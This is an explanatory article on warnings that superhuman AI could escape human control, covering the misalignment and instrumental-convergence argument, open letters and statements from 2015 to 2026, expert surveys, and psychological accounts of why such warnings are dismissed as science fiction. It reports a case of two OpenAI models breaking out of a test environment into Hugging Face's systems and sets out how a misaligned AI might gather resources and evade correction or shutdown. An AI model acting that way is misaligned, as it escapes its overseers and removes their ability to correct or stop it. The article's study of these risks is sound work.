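# Public warnings about superhuman AI and why they are dismissed as science fiction

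## What do the warnings about superhuman AI say, and to whom are they addressed?

Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers, technology executives and campaigners have warned that artificial intelligence more capable than people could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. They have issued this warning in open letters, a one-sentence statement and a popular book, and many people have dismissed it as science fiction. The dismissal is about as old as the warnings, as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) shows. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people feared superintelligent machines within a few decades while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

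### The terms and the argument

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that reasons at or above the human level in most areas, which is a lower standard.

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is superhuman in everything. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare for a change on that scale or larger, according to the law firm CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). People can agree with this warning without expecting AI to cause any deaths.

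An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes a future in which people survive but never again have a say in their own affairs. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The warnings concern a system that nobody can stop, whereas in this case Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model.

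The argument behind the warnings starts with AI companies' attempts to build systems that surpass people, including at AI research. Each generation of systems could then help to design the next one faster than people can follow. Developers train a system rather than write out its goals, and training can leave it pursuing something they did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. (A "goal" here is only an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about; the system need not have feelings or malice.) Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the system off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to gather resources and get round interference. This step in the argument is usually called instrumental convergence. According to an essay in the British magazine New Humanist, humans could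 be both a resource and an obstacle to such a system. People would fail to correct the system if it also outperformed them.

Critics mostly challenge the assumptions of the argument above. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with thin support, a tendency to attribute human qualities to machines, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. In their view, nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Some of the papers they read make loss of control depend on machines becoming conscious or self-aware. The argument above doesn't, so the criticism about human qualities applies less to it than to those papers. The criticism about infrastructure is harder to answer. An AI system needs electricity, hardware and people willing to run it, and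 the short version of the argument doesn't explain how the system would gain control of them.

### What a listener can grant or refuse

Someone who hears that AI could wipe out humanity can separately accept or reject four claims: that it is possible, that it is likely, that it is urgent, and that something should be done. People often argue as though accepting or rejecting one claim meant doing the same with the others.

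The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejects the possibility of superhuman AI, at least in any future worth planning for. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," Common Dreams, an American news site, quoted Prescod-Weinstein as writing in November 2026. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues instead that doom is unlikely, and according to New Humanist puts its odds below those of an asteroid strike. A person can also think superhuman AI is dangerous but not urgent because it is a century away, whereas Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, warned in the autumn of 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. The investor Peter Thiel has warned that overregulation driven by fear could do more harm than good, a view compatible with believing that the danger is real.

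A person who thinks catastrophe is improbable may still want precautions, because the loss would be total. Several of the public statements depend on signatories who hold this view.

### Framing

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress and which words to use. When a speaker only rewords a fact, communication researchers call it equivalence framing. For example, "a 5% chance of extinction" and "a 95% chance that humanity avoids extinction" express the same estimate, so if an audience reacts differently to them, the wording alone is the cause.

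Far more often, a speaker stresses a different aspect of the issue, which is known as emphasis framing. One campaigner talks about extinction and another about lost jobs. These messages carry different information, so a listener moved only by the talk of jobs may care more about jobs or find that claim better supported, and has not necessarily been misled by the wording. When an experiment finds that one message "works better" than another, the interpretation depends heavily on which kind of framing the experimenters varied.

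The joint statements of the past decade differ mainly in emphasis, but also in whom they address and how many of the four claims a signatory had to accept.

### The public statements, 2015 to 2026

The first of the big open letters, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), hardly reads as a warning. It came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In it, AI researchers recommended that their own field do more work on making AI safe and useful. They mentioned the eradication of disease and poverty as a prospect, but described the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Thousands more signed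 later. The signatories included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had co-written a newspaper article about the dangers of superhuman AI in 2014. The mild wording also brought in people who would not have signed anything about extinction, such as LeCun and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", though it did not use the word "extinction". When the letter came out, Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that it had more than 1,100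 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 30,000.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei). No leader of Meta signed. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. On its web page, *Statement on AI Risk*, they explain that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. The statement was therefore partly addressed to other experts who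 might have been keeping quiet.

Signatories of the one-sentence CAIS statement accept that extinction is possible and that reducing the risk deserves priority, but they don't commit to a probability, a date or a policy. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further by putting the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had ranked only the priority of reducing it. In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he wanted to reach the AI industry and the world's governments.

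Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, wrote their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for general readers. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, every human being will die. The CAIS signatories left open how likely extinction was, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict it outright if superintelligence is built this way. Listeners easily miss that condition. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that extinction is inevitable, and they wrote the book to persuade people to prevent such a system from being built.

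A month later the Future of Life Institute also called for prevention, in terms that a much wider group could accept. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement's release to 22 October. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It names no addressee, though only governments could impose such a ban. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin), lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The press release came with a public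 poll, and its list of dangers runs from economic displacement to extinction. The institute's counter showed 134,015 signatures by June 2026.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He read it as a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone proceeds. Both readings fit the text, and that ambiguity probably helped hold such a broad coalition together.

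On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI developers warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of "a real risk" that AI, by automating AI research, will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to back joint work between countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who resigned that September. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

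Press reports disagree about how many people signed, because the number kept rising. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's own page soon showed 1,171, and the programmer Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August. By one count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn headcounts, the signatories were about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. A much larger proportion of senior researchers signed.

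In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes how the wording attracted those signatories. The drafters asked for preparation instead of a slowdown, chose "pace" over "pause", and did not state the full scope of the danger. This allowed Dean Ball of OpenAI to sign while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, and Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, to sign while writing that humanity must slow the race to survive. Mowshowitz thinks the compromise was justified, but Soares disagrees in a critique that Mowshowitz reprints. Soares objects to the letter's opening, where the signatories concede that a better future "is not guaranteed". He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising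 the better commutes.

The letter was cautious, but CNN's coverage simplified it. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. This changes the substance of the request, since the signatories had asked for the means to slow AI down and had left open whether anyone should use them.

Company leaders have also continued to issue warnings under their own names. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. He called on the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from those it is taking now. In the Common Dreams report, the statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang had not proposed government intervention or offered to slow Meta down.

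### How far experts agree

Signatures show that some experts are worried, but finding out how many are not requires a survey. In October 2023 the largest such survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 who answered a question on the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports from the same data that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

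Half of these researchers put the risk at 5% or less, and the rest gave answers across most of the scale, so campaigners and sceptics can both quote the survey accurately. Because the question combined extinction with disempowerment, it is also unclear how many respondents had deaths in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt, cites a question with a different emphasis, on which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task.

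Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, thinks the survey's questions bias its results. He had signed the mild 2015 letter but declined to take part in the survey because many of its questions took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey team approached about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. If people who worry about extinction were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took steps to limit and measure this bias, but such checks cannot recover the opinions of people who did not reply.

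Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more than those in the survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio, above 95% for Yudkowsky and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's 10–25% is the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could fall well short of extinction.

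The best figures on what AI researchers believe date from 2023, the year of GPT-4, before the advances that prompted the employees' letter of 2026. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 the results were still "coming soon", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Kauk, writing in November 2026, still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. Kauk put the same question, word for word, to 241 AI language models, and their median answer was 10%. This can't replace a new survey of people because, as Kauk points out, the models had probably learned from the published polls.

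## Why does the claim sound like science fiction?

Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, yet many people who hear about it think first of a film. Scholars and campaigners have attributed this reaction to familiar stories, habits of judgement, reluctance to think about death and fear of ridicule. Some of these explanations rest on well-known experiments, though hardly any of those experiments involved AI. Others rest on little more than one writer's impressions.

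### A century of rebellious machines

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rebel against their masters and destroy them. Writers and film-makers have reused the plot ever since, most famously in the *Terminator* films. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre, gives several reasons why the story keeps coming back, none of which depends on how likely a machine rebellion is. Film needs actors, so screenwriters give the AI a human body. Conflict holds an audience, whereas a story about a perfect world is dull. Studios like to fund films that resemble earlier successes, and journalists in a hurry use familiar pictures. At the time, many British newspapers and websites illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator, so their readers saw the warning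 alongside an image from the films.

This explanation has two steps: people get their picture of dangerous AI from stories, and then they treat a real warning as another story. The Royal Society had decent evidence for the first step from four workshops in 2017 and 2018, which brought together more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. One analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that control and its loss were a recurring motif in films about AI. But nobody at the workshops tested the second step. The participants mostly worried about the opposite reaction, that films would frighten people into "false fears" and bad regulation. They were writing in 2018 and thought human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all.

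A comparison between countries could test this explanation. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a Royal Society announcement, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat typical of the friendlier machines in Japanese fiction. If stories drive the dismissal, people who grew up with Doraemon should react differently to a warning about extinction. They might take it more seriously because it is less familiar, or they might find it even stranger. The workshops covered only the English-speaking West, and the Royal Society listed comparisons with other regions as future work.

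Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who both worked on the project, also surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each of which turns into a paired fear if people lose control. The hope of a life without work, for example, is paired with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope of power over others with the fear that the machines will rise up.

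*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, then surveyed a representative panel of 1,078 British people about all eight ideas, some years before ChatGPT. The table gives the share of respondents who had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, and the shares who rated it likely (8 to 10 on a ten-point scale) or unlikely (1 to 3).

| Idea | Had heard it | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
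| We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 12% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 42% | 7% |
| We come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% |
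| Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% |

The four best-known ideas are also the four that more people called likely than unlikely. This is a problem for the cultural explanation, because familiar ideas seem to have been easier to believe. But differences in wording may also explain the pattern. Cave and colleagues point out that the less popular ideas were worded more extremely ("live forever", "the perfect friend"). The statement about powerful computers, which they call the "uprising" narrative, was mild by comparison and didn't mention anyone dying. They also didn't ask whether people knew an idea from films or from the news.

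They also asked respondents to describe AI as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, 25% mentioned robots, an image people can easily pick up from fiction. Only 14 (about 2%) mentioned fiction itself, and every specific work they named was a film or television series. Better-off and better-educated respondents were more likely to have heard of the uprising (47% versus 39%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, who had expected tabloid newspapers, with their Terminator pictures, to make the idea better known among the other respondents.

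### Judging the warning by the film

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky described how the second step might work. He wrote that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people immediately brought up something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the stories were true, but they treated the events as if they had happened on another planet and might happen here too.

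According to Yudkowsky, science fiction does damage by leading people to the wrong questions. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* asks who would win a war between people and machines, or whether AIs will really be like that, and doesn't think to ask what goals a system might acquire in training. They may reasonably decide that marching robot armies are silly, and then believe they have answered the warning. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that no film shows humanity suddenly going extinct without a fight, because nobody would enjoy watching it. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, adds that the hero of a film usually outwits the machine. A listener who accepts the danger may therefore still expect a happy ending.

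Psychologists usually explain why a film comes to mind first by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a 2006 draft of a chapter that appeared in 2008, reviews similar findings about danger. People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, and researchers found that these errors correlated with the coverage in two newspapers at 0.85 and 0.89. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance of one.

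Experts also have few examples to draw on. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner, who studies international relations, discusses the warnings of spring 2023, when the investor Ian Hogarth referred to *Jurassic Park* in a *Financial Times* essay on the dangers of AI. Drezner thinks history has so few cases of a new technology threatening everyone that it is surprising people don't mention the Terminator more often.

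Availability could push belief in either direction. People have no real human extinctions to recall, which should make the warning seem less likely, but they can recall plenty of vivid fictional ones, which should make it seem more likely. Adding detail can also make a story seem more probable. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the superpowers than another group gave to the suspension alone, although two events together can't be more probable than either one.

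A vivid film can make a listener disbelieve the claim only if the listener notices that the film is fictional and counts that against the claim. This seems plausible, but it is still a guess. People appear to reason this way when they say "that's just *Terminator*", but Drezner mentions research suggesting that people process fiction and nonfiction in much the same way.

### The feeling that something is absurd

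A claim can also sound ridiculous to someone who has never seen the films. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky suggested that people judge a claim improbable when it looks unlike anything they think of as normal. This usually works, since most objects do fall down and most strangers who promise a pot of gold are lying. It fails when someone has better information than how the claim looks on the surface. For example, a person who understands buoyancy can calculate that a helium balloon will rise. They should trust the calculation even though rising objects look absurd, but many people would still want to see the balloon rise.

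The argument about misaligned goals is a bit like the buoyancy calculation. A listener has to follow several abstract steps to understand it, whereas "a computer program kills everybody" sounds absurd at once. Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly when an absurd claim comes with a demand. On this view, someone who reports seeing a little blue man in the street would get a milder reaction than someone who adds that the man will bring you gold if you hand over your wallet. If he is right, a call to ban superintelligence should provoke more scorn than a prediction about it.

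Yudkowsky proposed the idea tentatively, beginning with "If there is an absurdity heuristic". He modelled it on the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a stereotype, which has experimental support. In the most famous experiment, psychologists described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda, and 89% of 88 students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Yudkowsky offered no comparable experiment in which people dismissed a true claim because it sounded absurd.

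### Remote events and fast growth

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on mobilising the public about AI, that an AI takeover feels psychologically distant because nobody has lived through anything like it. Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or personal relevance. They rely on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Applying this finding about memory to what people believe takes a further assumption. Extinction was the weakest theme in their own message test, which fits their explanation but can't show that distance was the reason.

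Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though nobody had experienced a full nuclear war either. They reply that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation is reasonable, but it was made after the event and rests on one case. The film also complicates the cultural explanation, because a work of fiction made a danger feel more real.

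Yudkowsky noticed that people who would be horrified to hear that their own child had cancer could calmly discuss the end of humanity, as though it belonged to a "separate magisterium" of novels, myths and philosophy books. He called this observation anecdotal and said that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. The nearest evidence in his chapter is about scope neglect, people's weak response to the size of a harm. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A warning about eight billion deaths might therefore feel little worse than a warning about a few million. Scope neglect could explain why people are not more alarmed by such a warning, but not why they associate it with fiction.

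The British survey gives a little evidence about how far off people think such computers are. Among people aged 16 to 34, 20% expected computers more powerful than humans to affect them in their own lifetime, as did 21% of people over 55. If respondents had expected such computers only in the late 21st century, far more young people than older people should have said yes. Those who said yes may have expected them soon, or they may have ticked the box without thinking about dates.

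Underestimating exponential growth would make the danger seem further off than it is. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. As an invented example, suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After one year it can do four-hour tasks, a gain of three hours. Someone who expects the same gain every year will predict 16-hour tasks after five years, or two days' work. But five years contain ten doublings, so the system will actually do 1,024-hour tasks, which is about six months of full-time work and 64 times the prediction. Three-quarters of that growth comes in the fifth year, so there is much less to notice before then.

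Psychologists have known about this bias since the 1970s, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work that found it even in highly educated people who already knew about it. They think it explains why scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI speeds up AI research, feel unrealistic to the public. The bias is among the better-established effects in this section, but the evidence connecting it to the dismissal of AI warnings is much weaker, because these experiments did not show that the people who misjudge growth are the ones who dismiss the warnings. A sceptic may also understand the arithmetic but doubt that AI will keep improving exponentially.

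### Avoiding thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues put the avoidance of death first among their psychological explanations. They take it from terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding on more tightly to their self-esteem and worldview. A message like "everyone dies" would trigger this defence, so the audience would reject the message.

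*Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard experiment. Some participants write about their own death, while others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country, along with its author. According to the theory, participants who wrote about death should favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

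The largest attempt to repeat such a result failed. For *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested a classic 1994 finding on 2,220 people. The organisers wanted to know whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise. According to the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* page, they compared a procedure developed with the original authors against procedures that other researchers had designed themselves. The effect did not appear under any conditions, so the comparison could not answer their question. Across all the laboratories, people who had thought about death differed from people who had not by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The organisers concluded that the original finding was a false positive, or that it depends on conditions that nobody yet understands or that no longer exist.

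Treger and colleagues reported more failed replications in 2023. Supporters can still cite a very large literature, but its size is weak support for the theory. A 2025 review by Chen and colleagues covered more than 800 studies and addressed publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a blog post by a critic of the field, suggests that the review may be the end of the theory.

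Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested one part of the theory with 22 laboratories in 11 countries and 3,447 participants. They confirmed that a reminder of death brings thoughts of death to mind, especially if researchers measure them straight away. So a warning about extinction probably makes people think about dying. But the large replication did not find the next stage, in which those thoughts make people defensive, and the explanation of dismissal depends on that stage. Even if people did become defensive, they would cling to whatever they already believed, which for someone who distrusts technology companies might mean accepting the warning.

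Many people dislike talking about death, whether or not the theory is correct. But a person who changes the subject has not necessarily decided that the danger is fictional.

### Keeping quiet for fear of ridicule

Some people take the warning seriously but don't say so because they expect others to laugh. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said, "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". PauseAI thinks the risk is especially high for politicians, who could look foolish on a technical subject as well as sound mad. Bengio said he came late to the problem because it was hard on his ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and he "didn't want to think too much about it".

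When people stay silent about a danger, they can mislead others into thinking there isn't one. Yudkowsky cites an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in the 1960s, in which smoke entered a room from under a door. When people were alone, 75% left to report it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of groups. When one person sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who deliberately ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Each person tries to appear calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees calm faces. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Similarly, someone who hears that AI might kill everyone, then sees colleagues and newsreaders carrying on as usual, may conclude that the danger can't be real.

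The experiment shows how strongly other people's calm can affect us, but not why. Some participants may have feared embarrassment, and others may have decided that the smoke was harmless. For AI, the evidence that ridicule keeps people quiet consists mainly of personal accounts, and PauseAI, which collected the ones above, wants AI development to stop. Still, the organisers of the CAIS statement published it partly to counter this kind of silence. Speaking up has probably become easier since then, but many signatories of the AI employees' letter of July 2026 withheld their names. They may have feared their employers more than ridicule.

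### What people say when asked

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed the one-sentence statement to 1,101 Americans in 2023 and asked them to explain their reaction. It then sorted the comments from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count under several themes or none.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
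|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it (not conscious, intelligent or independent enough) | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people gave science fiction as a reason. One of them wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, so the people who openly call the danger science fiction seem to be a small part of a minority, even though the comparison comes up constantly in online arguments.

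The figure is probably a little low, because the coders at Rethink Priorities went by what people explicitly wrote, and some respondents expressed much the same feeling in other words. One dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales", and another called the risk "really far-fetched". Other comments, from only about one respondent in eighteen, suggest that people were picturing the AI of films without mentioning any. These respondents argued that AI has no emotions and so no reason to take over, or that it could do nothing without a body. Yudkowsky's account of fictional examples would lead us to expect such arguments, because a film villain needs motives and a body. But the argument behind the warnings doesn't depend on consciousness, and a system could act through computers and the people who use them.

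A better explanation is that the danger seems far off. "Not yet" was one of the most common themes, and many who named other problems said that those were happening now. One respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Another had written a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and was still waiting for them 39 years later. Many seemed to think that nobody needs to worry yet if AI can't cause extinction today, but they didn't explain why there would be time to act later. People could hold that attitude because they underestimate growth, or because they have thought about it and expect progress to be slow.

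The theme of other problems needs more cautious interpretation because the statement itself places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents may object to that comparison and still think AI is dangerous. Younger respondents raised other problems much more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), and many comments on this theme mentioned climate change. The sample was also young, with an average age of 34, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the population.

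David Moss, who wrote up the study, warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations for a reaction whose real cause they don't know. This makes the survey almost useless for testing two of the explanations above, because people are unlikely to report that they avoid thoughts of death or that they disagreed because their friends would laugh. Science fiction may also matter more than the 2.9% figure suggests. A person might think of *The Terminator*, lose interest, and then write in the survey that climate change is more urgent. Moss adds that people can have several sufficient reasons at once, so a person could still disagree after a campaigner had completely answered their point about climate change.

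## Is resemblance to science fiction a reason to disbelieve it?

Someone who says "that's just *The Terminator*" may only be describing a reaction, but the remark also works as an argument. The argument is that screenwriters pick plots because they are exciting, whether or not they could happen, so a warning that matches the plot of some famous films is probably an exciting story too.

Both premises are true, but they don't support the conclusion on their own. Screenwriters' habits are a reason to doubt AI researchers' warnings only if the researchers took the idea from films or the public mostly hears about dangers that would make good films. The science writer Philip Ball says something close to the second in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), where he argues that predictions of doom or utopia always get more clicks than descriptions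 of AI as a useful tool. That is a good reason to expect exaggeration in the news, though real dangers attract clicks too.

Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, because two students can reach the same right answer independently. If AI researchers' warnings included the human body, hatred of people and winnable war that films need for dramatic reasons, borrowing from films would be a fair guess. The argument about misaligned goals includes none of these. It shares with the films only a machine that people can't stop, and a researcher could think of that independently.

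### A worked example

How much the resemblance should lower someone's belief in a warning depends on what share of false dangers fiction had already described, compared with the share of true ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts issue 1,000 warnings about new kinds of catastrophe, that 50 of them (5%) are true, and that novels or films had already described 80% of the 950 false dangers. The table shows the result under four assumptions about how many of the true dangers had also been described.

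| Share of true dangers already in fiction | True warnings that resemble fiction | False warnings that resemble fiction | Chance that a warning resembling fiction is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 760 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 30 | 760 | 3.8% |
| 20% | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |
| 2% | 1 | 760 | 0.1% |

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, by counting cases. If fiction covers true and false dangers equally often, the resemblance is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 5%. The chance would fall to 0.1% only if writers had missed 49 of the 50 true dangers.

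Nobody has counted the real cases, but writers have imagined so many disasters that they have probably covered most of the true ones too. In 1914, for example, H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs, 31 years before Hiroshima. The actual ratio is therefore likely to be nearer the top of the table than the bottom, so the resemblance justifies at most a small reduction in belief.

Resemblance to science fiction matters less as a listener learns more. A person who knows nothing else about AI might reasonably give it a little weight. Once they have examined the argument about goals and control, they have much better evidence.

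### Too many details

Yudkowsky's example of the Russian invasion of Poland suggests a better reason for suspicion, since every added event makes a story less probable. Suppose an account of an AI takeover has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸). At 60% per step, the chance is less than 2%. *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, a review from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on similar grounds, arguing that its many contingencies "deeply handicap" their case.

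Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a novelist has to choose one plot, whereas their warning comes true if any route leads to catastrophe. For example, if 20 independent routes each had a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 33%.

The routes in this reply all require a superhuman AI with a misaligned goal that people fail to correct, so they aren't independent. If the chance of that is 10%, their combined probability can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are. The reply is therefore a good answer to "How exactly would it kill us?" but a weak one to doubts about goals or control.

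Critics can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities by splitting one step into five and giving each a modest probability. This can make almost any future look unlikely, including one in which every powerful AI system stays under control for a century.

### The sceptics' other arguments

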